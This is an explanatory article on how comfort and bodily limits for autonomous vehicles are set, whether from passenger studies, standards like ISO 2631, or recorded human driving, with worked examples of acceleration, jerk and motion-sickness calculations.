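# Learning human comfort and bodily limits from demonstrations in autonomous driving

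## Acceleration, jerk and the parts of a driving system

In an automated car, software sets how hard the car brakes, speeds up and turns. Human drivers judge this by feel, but software needs either explicit limits or a network that has learned the equivalent from examples. If the limits are too tight, the car corners very slowly and takes too long to stop, while limits that are too loose make passengers lurch against their belts, feel sick or, in a shuttle with standing room, fall over. Researchers study where the limits should come from and how to make a car keep to them.

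### Acceleration and jerk

Longitudinal acceleration is the rate at which speed changes along the car's heading, in metres per second squared (m/s²), and is negative under braking. Lateral acceleration is the sideways acceleration in a turn. Jerk is the rate at which either acceleration changes, in m/s³. Passengers feel acceleration as a steady push from the seat or the belt, and jerk as a change in that push.

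A car approaches a red light at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The driver squeezes the brake over one second until the car is slowing at 2 m/s², holds the pedal there for four seconds, and eases off during the last second.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Jerk over the next half second (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 10.00 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 9.75 | −1 | −2 |
| 1.0 | 9.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 8.00 | −2 | 0 |
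| 2.0 | 7.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 6.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 5.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 4.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 3.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 2.00 | −2 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 1.00 | −2 | +2 |
| 5.5 | 0.25 | −1 | +2 |
| 6.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

This stop takes 6 seconds and 30 metres. If the driver instead brakes at 2 m/s² from the start and holds that until the car stops, the car needs only 5 seconds and 25 metres, with the same peak deceleration. But the acceleration now jumps by 2 m/s² at each end, and if a jump lasts a tenth of a second, the jerk is 20 m/s³, ten times the earlier figure. The jump at standstill makes passengers' heads nod at the end of a clumsy stop. The smoother stop takes five more metres, which hardly matters at a light the driver saw from far off but matters a great deal if a pedestrian is 27 metres ahead.

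Jerk is harder to measure than acceleration because its value depends on the time window used to compute it. The peak jerk of the two stops differs tenfold over a tenth of a second, but is 2 m/s³ for both over a full second. De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, point out that earlier rail and road studies smoothed their signals before computing jerk, and suspect that this removed some of the jolts people would have disliked. Without smoothing, noise dominates the result. An error of 0.1 m/s² in one of two acceleration readings taken a tenth of a second apart produces a false jerk of 1 m/s³, half of every jerk value in the table. Bae, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Driving like a Human driver instead of a Robocar*, found the jerk signal from their converted Kia's motion sensor too noisy to use, so their jerk limits applied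 only to the speeds the software planned.

### Turning, and the bicycle model

For turns, most planners and simulators use the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it ignores tyre slip. A car with wheelbase L (the distance between the axles) and front wheels at angle δ then drives a circle of radius L / tan δ. Curvature is one divided by that radius, and the only relation needed from here on is

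lateral acceleration = speed² × curvature.

Lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so a limit on it acts in practice as a speed limit for each curve. On a curve with a radius of 50 metres (curvature 0.02 per metre), a car has a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² at 10 m/s and 8 m/s² at 20 m/s. The limit also allows less steering at higher speeds. Under a fixed limit of 2 m/s², a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres may turn its front wheels by about 3.2 degrees at 10 m/s, but by less than 0.4 degrees at 30 m/s.

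The model is valid only while the tyres grip. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) sets the boundary at a lateral acceleration of half the friction coefficient times gravity, which is 4.9 m/s² for a friction coefficient of 1 (roughly dry asphalt) and about 1.5 m/s² for 0.3 (closer to snow). A lateral acceleration limit chosen for comfort on dry asphalt can therefore be outside the model's valid range on snow.

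A comfort limit is a bound on acceleration, jerk or a related quantity beyond which occupants find the ride unpleasant. All the limits in force at once define the comfort envelope, the set of motions that satisfy every one of them. Bae and colleagues use five numbers: one for speeding up, one for braking, one for lateral acceleration, and one for jerk in each direction. On a chart of longitudinal against lateral acceleration, their limits form a box. *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model* (2020) draws a circle instead, limiting the two accelerations combined:

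(longitudinal acceleration)² + (lateral acceleration)² ≤ (maximum)².

If combined acceleration is limited to 2 m/s², a car braking at 1.5 m/s² can have at most about 1.3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If braking and lateral acceleration are each limited to 2 m/s², the car can reach both limits at once, for a combined 2.8 m/s². The difference matters most when a car brakes into a bend.

### From sensors to the brakes

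Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and motion sensors supply raw data. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and a prediction module forecasts where those vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

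Newer systems train several of these stages together, or replace the whole chain with one network. The part that chooses how to drive is generally called the policy. It is a function, usually a trained network, that turns what the car observes into a planned path or a control command. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the outputs policies produce, from raw steering and throttle values to waypoints and full trajectories. The choice of output affects comfort because other software can calculate accelerations and jerks from a trajectory before the car moves, while a single throttle value covers only the next instant.

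### Hard and soft limits, and where they sit

A hard constraint is a limit that the planner or controller may not exceed. A soft constraint is a limit that it may exceed, but with a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 points times the square of any excess over the braking limit, and 1,000 points for a collision. Exceeding the limit by 3 m/s² adds only 90 points, so the planner brakes that hard to avoid a collision. A hard limit would have ruled out that manoeuvre. But if the penalty for exceeding a soft limit is too low, the planner will also accept a rough ride in ordinary driving to arrive slightly earlier.

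Limits of either kind can enter a driving system at several points, starting with the training data. If engineers train a policy only on smooth drivers, it will seldom brake hard, because the data contain little hard braking. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit imitation of human drivers for the natural feel of recent systems. A limit learned this way isn't recorded as a number, so nobody can look up its value.

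A planner ranks candidate trajectories by a score called the cost (in reinforcement learning the counterpart is the reward, with the sign reversed). Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a module that chooses the car's speed along a given path. According to its entry in ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, *autoware_velocity_smoother package from autoware_core repo*, the default method favours high speed and penalises the square of any violation of the speed, acceleration and jerk limits, so all three limits are soft at this step. For curves, the module first works out the highest speed that respects a lateral limit. The developers gave the normal jerk limit priority over this speed cap, so the module drops the cap if reaching it would take more than the normal jerk. As a result, the car does not slow at this stage for a sharp bend directly ahead.

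A limit can also be a condition that the planner's solution must meet, like the circular limit in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model*. This limit keeps the ride comfortable. It also stops the planner, whose vehicle model leaves out tyre slip, from planning to take corners faster than the tyres allow.

*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) builds the limit into the set of allowed actions. Every tenth of a second, the simulator computes which accelerations and steering rates would keep the car inside the envelope and restricts the policy's options to those.

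The last place is a check just before commands reach the vehicle. Autoware has one too, with limits on acceleration and jerk in both directions. Autoware's *vehicle_cmd_gate* states that the check is meant to catch abnormal commands and is "not a comfort filter"; if it cuts in often, something upstream needs tuning. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a similar division. A separate onboard layer tests every proposed trajectory against hard physics-based constraints and traffic law. Braking comfort is assessed by a different model, the Critic, which grades driving on the road and in simulation and helps to find behaviour that needs improvement.

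The passenger feels the car's actual motion, wherever the limit is set. Bae and colleagues planned a road test with a lateral acceleration limit of 1.5 m/s² but measured 1.93 m/s² at the first turn. The car's speed had lagged behind the plan, so it entered the turn a little too fast. In the bicycle relation, lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so about 13 per cent too much speed is enough to produce that overshoot.

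### Four ways to learn

A demonstration is a recorded stretch of human driving that serves as an example to learn from. Three of the methods in this field start from demonstrations:

- Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the action or path in the recording. Its known weakness, as Guan and colleagues explain, is that a small error carries the car into situations the recordings rarely contain, where further errors pile up.
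- Inverse reinforcement learning infers the cost or reward that the driver seems to be optimising. A planner can then apply that cost on roads where nobody recorded anything.
- Constraint inference looks for what the driver treats as forbidden. If a quicker way round a bend was open and no driver ever took it, an unstated limit may be the reason.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy drives, usually in simulation, and receives rewards and penalties for what happens. Training then adjusts it to increase the reward. The policy will drive comfortably only if comfort is built into the reward or the available actions. Developers often combine methods, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the common approach as behaviour cloning followed by reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous situations.

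### Discomfort, sickness and injury

"Comfort" covers three problems that have different causes, and a limit that deals with one may do little for the others.

Momentary discomfort comes from single events such as braking, a lane change or a bend. De Winkel and colleagues describe these as short pulses, which acceleration and jerk characterise well. Most of the limits described so far address this kind of discomfort.

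Motion sickness builds up. De Winkel and colleagues attribute it to slow, low-frequency motion over a long time, and Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort in Car Passengers*, associate it with dizziness, fatigue and nausea, as distinct from a general feeling of not being well. The international standard on whole-body vibration, ISO 2631, treats the two separately. For each it first weights the acceleration signal by frequency, with a different filter for sickness. It then computes

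- for discomfort, the root mean square: √( (1/T) ∫ a² dt );
- for sickness, a dose: √( ∫ a² dt ),

where a is the weighted acceleration and T the length of the ride. The only difference between the formulas is the division by T, and it has a large effect. If a ride goes on in the same manner for four times as long, its discomfort score stays put and its sickness dose doubles. An hour of gentle stop-and-go traffic can satisfy every limit on peak acceleration and jerk and still leave a passenger ill.

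Bodily limits are the bounds beyond which an occupant loses balance and falls, becomes sick or gets hurt, all of which can happen without a crash. *Human Response to Longitudinal Perturbations of Standing Passengers on Public Transport* (Krašna, Keller and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of 0.3 to 0.5 falls per million passenger-kilometres in moving vehicles, and examines the ordinary braking and pulling away in which standing bus passengers fall. A standing person keeps balance while the body's centre of mass stays above the area between and under the feet. Muscles need roughly 90 to 130 milliseconds to respond to a push, so a high jerk can topple someone even when the acceleration is low. Belted passengers in a car have much more margin than people standing in an automated shuttle, so a limit that suits a car may be dangerous in the shuttle.

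### Whose numbers?

Limits on acceleration and jerk can come from human driving, from engineers, or from both. Recorded driving is plentiful, and it shows how people adjust to rain, traffic and the shape of a road in ways that nobody has managed to write down. But the recorded driver was holding the wheel and knew when the next turn was coming, which a passenger often does not. Recordings also contain few emergencies. Engineers' limits can be inspected, and software can enforce them exactly. They still need a basis, though, and de Winkel and colleagues note that the ISO standard for one kind of adaptive cruise control limits acceleration and jerk without giving empirical grounds.

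The two sources also overlap. The envelope that Rothenhäusler and colleagues enforce as a hard rule comes from Bae and colleagues, who compiled it from measurements on public transport and tests of human drivers. Waymo writes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on high-quality manual driving data, and that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds that data. A policy trained on such miles learns partly from its own earlier driving, including whatever limits it had already acquired from human drivers and engineers.

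## How much acceleration and jerk people tolerate

Researchers have measured tolerance directly by moving people in simulators, trains and cars, then asking how it felt or recording who lost balance. De Winkel and colleagues tested 23 people in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, using short motion pulses like those in ordinary driving.

The simulator was the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. The participants were university staff and students with an average age of 29. They sat in the driver's seat wearing a belt and a neck collar, with their hands in their laps and their eyes closed. Each participant felt 136 pulses of acceleration in random order, either forward, backward, left or right. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³. In each pulse, the acceleration peaked in one direction and then equally in the opposite direction,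 which brought the platform back to rest. The acceleration followed a smooth sine curve in 60 of the pulses and a zigzag of straight lines in the other 76.

After each pulse, participants rated their discomfort with a number. A medium pulse, which everyone felt three times beforehand, counted as 100, so a pulse twice as unpleasant scored 200. At the end, participants wrote down the number they would give each of seven labels, from "Excellent" to "Terrible". The researchers used these answers to put everyone's ratings on one scale and work out the peak acceleration at which a typical participant moved from one label to the next. The table gives the upper limit of peak acceleration for each label, for sine pulses with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

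| Label | Forward (m/s²) | Backward (m/s²) | Lateral (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

De Winkel and colleagues suggest the upper end of the "So-so" rating as the limit of acceptable acceleration. They had expected lateral and backward motion to feel worse because the seat supports the body less in those directions.

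The backward column conflicts with an assumption in some driving software that people tolerate braking better than accelerating. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, for example, allow their policy to brake harder than it accelerates for this reason. In Delft, 12 participants found backward pulses less comfortable than forward ones, and 6 found them more comfortable. But every pulse pushed the body both ways, so the experiment compared speeding up and then braking with the same two pushes in reverse order. The 0.10 m/s² gap therefore can't show whether people tolerate braking or accelerating better. The driver profiles behind the software's assumption are not much better evidence, since drivers may brake harder than they accelerate simply because traffic makes them.

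### Why higher jerk felt slightly better

At a given peak acceleration, the Delft participants on average found pulses with higher jerk slightly less uncomfortable. The likely reason is that those pulses were shorter. For a sine pulse,

peak jerk = 2π × peak acceleration / duration,

so with the peak acceleration fixed, jerk can rise only if the pulse gets shorter. A pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds at a jerk of 8 m/s³ and 0.46 seconds at 15 m/s³. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a harsher onset from that of a quicker end. Some participants said afterwards that the sharpest pulses were over too soon to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. Jerk affected the ratings of 18 people, lowering discomfort for 12 and raising it for 6, and their height, weight, age and sex did not explain who was who.

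The average effect of jerk was also small. In the model that de Winkel and colleagues fitted to all the ratings together, discomfort rises by about 2.3 labels for each extra m/s² of peak acceleration and falls by about 0.05 of a label for each extra m/s³ of jerk. Raising jerk from 5 to 15 m/s³ therefore lowers discomfort by half a label, and an extra 0.23 m/s² of peak acceleration cancels that reduction.

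De Winkel and colleagues do not conclude that jerk is harmless, and their experiment does not support designing a planner that brakes abruptly. They tested jerk only up to 15 m/s³ and left out block-shaped accelerations, in which the force is applied all at once, as in abrupt braking. The platform could also travel only about half a metre from its centre, so a sine pulse peaking at 2 m/s² could last no more than about 1.3 seconds. A real stop takes several seconds, and a driver can soften its start and end without lengthening it much.

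The result weakens the case for a low, fixed jerk cap. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets such a cap at 0.9 m/s³ in either direction. Every pulse in Delft exceeded that, yet typical participants rated forward pulses at 8 m/s³ as "Good" or better if the peak acceleration stayed below 0.89 m/s². Under the cap, a car braking from 50 km/h would also need 2.2 seconds to reach a deceleration of 2 m/s², and would travel 29 metres in that time. For seated passengers, the evidence supports a limit on peak acceleration much better than a single limit on jerk. A jerk limit that also took account of how long the force lasts would fit the ratings more closely.

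### Older limits and the effect of filtering

Many jerk limits come from research on public transport. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1976) reviewed eleven experiments on speeding up and braking. Most found steady accelerations of 0.11 to 0.15 g (1.08 to 1.47 m/s²) acceptable, a range that includes the Delft limit of 1.23 m/s². Hoberock thought passengers were unlikely to accept a jerk above 0.30 g per second (2.94 m/s³), but warned that the experiments differed too much to justify any particular combination of acceleration and jerk.

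The studies differed in who rated the rides. Eight managers at General Motors' proving grounds described stops from 70 mph as comfortable at an average deceleration of 2.6 m/s², which is beyond "Terrible" on the Delft scale. Specialists' ratings may not represent those of ordinary passengers. When transport engineers and laboratory staff with no transport background rode the same automated shuttles, the male engineers gave milder ratings than the male laboratory staff in nine out of ten comparisons.

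The usual reference for sideways motion is Förstberg (2000), *Ride comfort and motion sickness in tilting trains*, a Swedish study of seated rail passengers on curved track. De Winkel and colleagues cite its finding that 20 per cent of passengers reported discomfort at a lateral acceleration of 0.84 m/s² and a jerk of 0.42 m/s³, and half at 1.18 m/s² and 0.6 m/s³. These accelerations are close to the Delft lateral limit of 0.98 m/s², but the jerks are at most about a fifth of Hoberock's figure.

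Filtering could account for much of that gap. Swedish researchers in 1984 removed noise from their jerk signal with a filter that kept mainly frequencies below 0.3 Hz, or about one swing every three seconds. A simple (first-order) filter of this type lets through only 29 per cent of a jerk that swings once a second, so a true peak of 3.1 m/s³ would appear in the results as 0.9 m/s³. An engineer who copied 0.9 into a planner that computes jerk without the filter would hold the car to a limit more than three times as strict as the passengers' answers implied. In Förstberg's data, a different pair of filters lowered the acceleration threshold to 0.52 m/s² and raised the jerk threshold to 1.18 m/s³, between two and three times its earlier values.

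A published jerk threshold is therefore of little use without the filter applied to the measurements, but people tend to cite only the number. Bae and colleagues reasoned that people sitting in a car can tolerate more acceleration than people standing in a subway train, and suggested a limit of about 2 m/s² for car passengers. For jerk, they kept 0.9 m/s³, the top of the range they had found for public transport.

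### What ISO 2631 computes

The vibration model in ISO 2631 scores discomfort as the root mean square of weighted acceleration, giving most weight to horizontal motion between 0.5 and 2 Hz. The standard labels scores below 0.315 m/s² "not uncomfortable" and scores above 2 m/s² "extremely uncomfortable", with overlapping bands between.

An average of this kind suits steady vibration but hides single events. The smooth six-second stop at the red light, for example, peaks at 2 m/s². Without the frequency filter, the root mean square over the stop alone is 1.76 m/s², which counts as "very uncomfortable". Over a ten-minute ride with no other acceleration, the same stop gives 0.18 m/s², which counts as "not uncomfortable".

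On the Delft pulses, the model explained only 24 per cent of the variation in ratings for the median participant. Its filter makes predicted discomfort rise with frequency over the range tested, but the participants' discomfort fell.

ISO 2631 also has a shock model, which its authors designed for spinal health rather than comfort. It estimates how the lower spine responds to a jolt, picks out the peaks A₁, A₂ and so on in that response, and combines them into a dose:

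D = (A₁⁶ + A₂⁶ + …)^(1/6).

Because of the sixth power, the dose depends almost entirely on the largest peak. A second peak of equal size raises it by only 12 per cent, and one that is half as high raises it by less than 0.3 per cent. In Delft the dose explained 61 per cent of the variation, mostly because it closely follows peak acceleration. De Winkel and colleagues' model, which uses peak acceleration, jerk, direction and pulse shape, explained 75 per cent, but it applies only to the pulse shapes they tested.

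*Occupants' comfort* (Papaioannou, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a review of road and rail research, accepts the ISO filters as a baseline for continuous vibration. But it cites the Delft results as evidence that the standard does not match what people feel during sudden braking and steering.

### Ratings in real automated cars

People in real cars have tolerated harder deceleration than the Delft thresholds suggest. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, put 36 people in an automated Volkswagen Golf on a German test track. The car slowed for bends, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign, with peak decelerations of 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². Average comfort ratings were above 6 out of 7 in all four situations. On the Delft scale, a backward pulse of 1.0 m/s² is rated "So-so" and one of 1.5 m/s² is rated "Bad".

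Several things could explain the difference. The Golf built up its braking gently, with a jerk of at most 1.0 m/s³. Its passengers rode the same loop repeatedly, and the dashboard showed the next manoeuvre, whereas participants in Delft said that not knowing what was coming was unpleasant in itself. A view of the road seems to matter less, because Horn and colleagues found no significant difference in comfort when passengers played a phone game. Novelty may also have raised the scores. *Test-track and On-road studies*, a preprint on carsickness experiments, notes that participants in automated-driving tests may find the technology exciting.

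Horn and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement of the smallest difference in jerk that people notice, which averaged 0.53 m/s³. Many passengers therefore could not tell a jerk limit of 0.6 m/s³ from one of 0.9 m/s³.

*Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026) tested much harder braking. On a test track, 41 people rode in an automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s² for pedestrian crossings and blind intersections. Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, though 2.5 m/s² would be rated "Terrible" in the Delft study. When a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly, they accepted 3.5 m/s² as well. At the intersections, the presence of another car changed the ratings less than the braking rate did. The simulator thresholds are therefore useful for ranking motions, but not as absolute limits for a car whose passengers can see why it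 is braking.

Such experiments would be easier to compare if they all recorded the same quantities. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a test plan for braking comfort in automated cars that includes recording acceleration, jerk and braking duration.

### Motion sickness as a dose

Hoberock noted that none of the eleven experiments studied repeated starts and stops. These build up the motion sickness dose defined in ISO 2631, √( ∫ a² dt ).

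Suppose a car in dense traffic speeds up and slows down in a smooth five-second cycle, with a peak acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Its peak jerk is 0.63 m/s³, which is below even the 0.9 m/s³ cap, and a forward pulse of that size was rated "Very good" in Delft. Suppose also that the standard's sickness filter, which gives more weight to slow motion, counts this motion in full. The average of a² over one cycle is 0.125, so the dose after an hour is √(0.125 × 3,600), or about 21 m/s^1.5. ISO 2631 estimates the percentage of people who vomit as one third of the dose, which is about 7 per cent here. That rule is for vertical motion, as on ships, but Papaioannou and colleagues name horizontal acceleration as the main cause of sickness on roads, so the percentage is only a rough guide for cars.

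Susceptibility to motion sickness varies widely between people. Of the 36 people in Horn and colleagues' experiment, 15 said that reading or using a phone on winding roads made them feel sick within one to five minutes.

The ISO motion sickness dose never decreases, even though people recover. Förstberg collected questionnaires from about 75 people on about 210 three-hour train rides, and ran another 320 half-hour rides in a simulator. These experiments led to a model in which sickness fades over time while new motion adds to it. A planner that used such a model could drive smoothly for a few minutes when a passenger felt queasy and count that time as recovery.

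The tilting trains also showed that reducing sickness can conflict with momentary comfort. Leaning into a bend reduces the sideways push on passengers, but the rolling motion makes them sick. Förstberg found that slower tilting reduced sickness, while less tilting could cause more moments of discomfort from lateral acceleration.

Papaioannou and colleagues expect automated cars to make more people sick, because occupants will read or work, may sit facing backward and may have no clear view of the road. They add that the usual models for predicting sickness neglect head motion, which can differ substantially from vehicle motion. Because testing for sickness on public roads is slow and hard to repeat, *Efficient Motion Sickness Assessment* (Harmankaya, Brietzke and colleagues, 2025) recreated road driving on a compact test track. Papaioannou and colleagues report that the recreated driving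 provoked sickness.

### Standing, frail and rear-facing passengers

The most detailed balance data that Hoberock reviews come from the 1930s, when an engineer named Hirshfeld had 110 people aged 11 to 78 stand on a small car that accelerated along a track. Electrical contacts registered when someone moved a foot or grabbed the handrail. The table shows the average acceleration people reached before losing balance when the acceleration increased steadily.

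| Position | Acceleration at loss of balance (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Facing backward, no support | 1.3 |
| Facing forward, no support | 1.6 |
| Facing sideways, no support | 1.9 |
| Facing forward, holding an overhead strap | 2.3 |
| Facing forward, holding a vertical pole | 2.7 |

Standing passengers kept their balance better when acceleration built up faster, until jerk reached roughly 2.1 m/s³. At an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², people facing forward without support were still in balance in 42 per cent of the tests with the lowest jerk and in 70 per cent of those with the highest, about 2 m/s³. Hirshfeld suggested that a firm start makes people brace, while a very gradual one leaves their posture slack. At jerks of 3 m/s³ or more, nobody stayed in balance at an acceleration of 1.07 m/s². The percentages are rough because Hirshfeld used different people at different jerks and pooled the results.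 Still, they support a jerk cap of around 2 m/s³ for standing passengers more directly than the Delft ratings support any cap for seated ones.

Hirshfeld found no link between balance and age, sex or height. But Browning filmed several hundred people with luggage on an accelerating trolley in Britain around 1970, and recommended lower limits for the general public than for fit adults. A panel that watched the films chose limits that would keep passengers' movement slight: 0.88 m/s² for fit adults and 0.54 m/s² for the public, which included children and disabled people. An automated shuttle that anyone may board needs the lower limit, which is less than half of what Bae and colleagues proposed for a seated car occupant.

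Rear-facing seats have been studied less. De Winkel and colleagues expect their thresholds to hold in any seat if direction is measured relative to the passenger. Rear-facing passengers should then tolerate braking slightly better than forward-facing ones, because it presses them into the seat back. A Japanese railway experiment of the early 1960s found no such advantage. About 40 male students gave 7,000 ratings of a braking train, and their average rating reached the limit for normal service at 1.9 m/s² whether they faced forward or backward. Allowing for more sensitive riders (one standard deviation in the ratings) lowered the limit to 1.4 m/s² for those facing forward and 1.3 m/s² for those facing backward. The same allowance lowered the jerk limit for forward-facing riders from 11.8 to 2.9 m/s³. As in Delft, people differed far more over jerk than over acceleration.

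Standing passengers do worse when they face backward. In another Japanese braking test, half of the standing riders reported a strong feeling at 1.5 m/s² when facing forward and at 1.1 m/s² when facing backward. Backward-facing riders also did worse in Hirshfeld's experiment, even though they tipped towards their toes because the vehicle was speeding up, while those on the Japanese train tipped towards their heels because it was slowing down. Shuttle passengers may stand facing either way, so the limits for both accelerating and braking should allow for those who face backward.

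### Neck and back injury

None of these experiments identified a deceleration at which braking alone injures a belted occupant. De Winkel and colleagues went no higher than 2 m/s² and protected their participants' necks with collars, and Carlowitz and colleagues went no higher than 3.5 m/s². In the General Motors tests, the managers rated an average of 4.2 m/s² severe and uncomfortable, and objects slid off the seats, but the ratings did not measure injury. Tyres on dry asphalt can slow a car at close to 9.8 m/s², so an emergency stop can be nearly three times as hard as the hardest braking Carlowitz and colleagues tested. Evidence about injuries from such stops comes from accident reports, including some on robotaxi test drivers.

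There is more evidence on how long-term vibration affects the back. Papaioannou and colleagues cite research linking prolonged whole-body vibration to low-back pain, but ordinary car rides stay within the health guidance in ISO 2631. In one comparison they review, car drivers could drive for more than eight hours before reaching the recommended limits, while more than half of scooter and light motorcycle riders reached them within two hours. The standard's model for sudden jolts covers the lower spine but not the neck.

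## Fixed thresholds taken from recorded driving

A limit can also come from recorded driving, without asking any passenger. The simplest method assumes that whatever human drivers do nearly all the time is acceptable to the people in the car. It has five steps:

1. Record the car's position many times a second.
2. Differentiate the positions, which means dividing each change by the time it took. Doing this once gives speed, twice gives acceleration and three times gives jerk.
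3. Smooth the results to reduce measurement noise.
4. Take a high percentile of all the values, or the maximum.
5. Write that number into the driving software.

The choice of filter and percentile can change that number severalfold.

### Noise in differentiated data

Suppose a car records its position ten times a second, with a random error of 1 cm (one standard deviation) in each reading, unrelated to the errors before and after it. Each jerk value combines four successive positions:

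jerk = (p₄ − 3p₃ + 3p₂ − p₁) / (0.1 s)³.

Independent errors add as squares, so the multipliers 1, 3, 3 and 1 give 1 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 20. The table shows how quickly the error grows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Position | given | 0.01 m |
| Speed | √2 × 0.01 / 0.1 | 0.14 m/s |
| Acceleration | √6 × 0.01 / 0.1² | 2.4 m/s² |
| Jerk | √20 × 0.01 / 0.1³ | 45 m/s³ |

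If the errors follow a bell curve, 1 per cent of the jerk values from a parked car will exceed 115 m/s³ in size. Without smoothing, the five steps would set a jerk limit of 115 m/s³ from that car's data, which is too high to restrict anything. Recording more often increases the jerk error, which is eight times as large at 20 readings a second with the same 1 cm error.

Some smoothing is therefore unavoidable, and the threshold depends largely on how strong it is. In *Can vehicle longitudinal jerk be used to identify aggressive drivers?*, Feng, Bao and colleagues (2017) analysed sensor data from a naturalistic study, which records people's everyday driving. According to de Winkel and colleagues, Feng's team averaged acceleration over one second and then computed jerk over 0.3 seconds. Applying this method to the noisy positions above would reduce the jerk error from 45 to about 0.9 m/s³.

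This smoothing would also reduce real peaks in jerk. The gentle and abrupt stops at the red light, described earlier, have true peak jerks of 2 and 20 m/s³, but smoothing lowers them to about 1.85 and 2.0 m/s³. A jerk limit of 3 m/s³ would reject the abrupt stop in the raw signal but accept it in the smoothed one.

### What the 99th percentile contains

The 99th percentiles that de Winkel and colleagues quote from the study are 2.85 m/s² for acceleration and 2.6 m/s³ for jerk. With averaging over one second, a driver who goes from a steady speed to a deceleration of 2.85 m/s² cannot register a jerk above 2.85 m/s³, however suddenly they brake. The jerk figure therefore mostly reflects how hard people braked and accelerated, and only slightly how abruptly. This was one reason the Delft experiment tested jerks as high as 15 m/s³.

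Feng and colleagues tested whether jerk could identify aggressive drivers, rather than looking for a comfort limit. They used three separate definitions of an aggressive driver, based on speeding, tailgating, and involvement in crashes or near-crashes. They then counted how often each driver produced a large positive jerk with the gas pedal or a large negative jerk with the brake. Under all three definitions, aggressive drivers did both more often, and the braking count distinguished them from other drivers better. These drivers probably produce more than their share of the top 1 per cent of jerks, so they have the most influence on a limit set at the 99th percentile.

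Jerks far below that percentile can count as large. *A method for identifying aggressive driving by using naturalistic driving data* (Kovaceva and Isaksson-Hellman, 2018) cites Feng and colleagues for thresholds of −1.57 m/s³ for braking and 0.83 m/s³ for the gas pedal. It applies these thresholds to 93 European drivers following other cars on motorways, in 758 hours of recordings. Drivers from different countries crossed both thresholds at significantly different rates, and men crossed the braking threshold more often than women. *Identification of aggressive driving from naturalistic data in car-following situations* (2020) also found significant differences between drivers from five European countries. A limit that covers 99 per cent of driving in one country may therefore cover a different share in another.

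The threshold also depends on the type of road. De Winkel and colleagues recorded urban driving in The Hague and found a 99th-percentile acceleration of 2.2 m/s², nearly a quarter below the figure from Feng and colleagues.

Even within one dataset, the percentile depends on the mix of driving recorded. Suppose an engineer takes the 99th percentile of all moments in a recording, then adds an equal amount of motorway cruising at constant speed. The top 1 per cent of the enlarged dataset is the top 2 per cent of the original, so the limit falls to the old 98th percentile even though the original driving is unchanged. Counting braking events instead of moments avoids this problem but requires a definition of a braking event.

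The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a single emergency or sensor fault can set it and further recordings can only raise it. Bae and colleagues cite human driving tests in which 99 per cent of braking was between about 0.5 and 2 m/s², while the hardest braking reached 5.08 m/s². Using the maximum instead of the 99th percentile would allow about two and a half times as much deceleration.

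### The Occupant's Preference Metric

Bae and colleagues compiled their limits from earlier studies and let the occupant choose between sets of values. Their Occupant's Preference Metric consists of the five limits introduced earlier. They tried three sets of values, the first two in simulation and the third on the road.

| Limit | Cautious | Aggressive | Normal (road test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up (m/s²) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
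| Braking (m/s²) | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 0.9 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Lateral jerk (m/s³) | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The cautious profile closely follows measurements of public transport, where passengers stood freely in a subway at 0.93 m/s² and the largest average jerk was about 0.6 m/s³. It therefore applies limits suited to passengers who might fall over to people in car seats.

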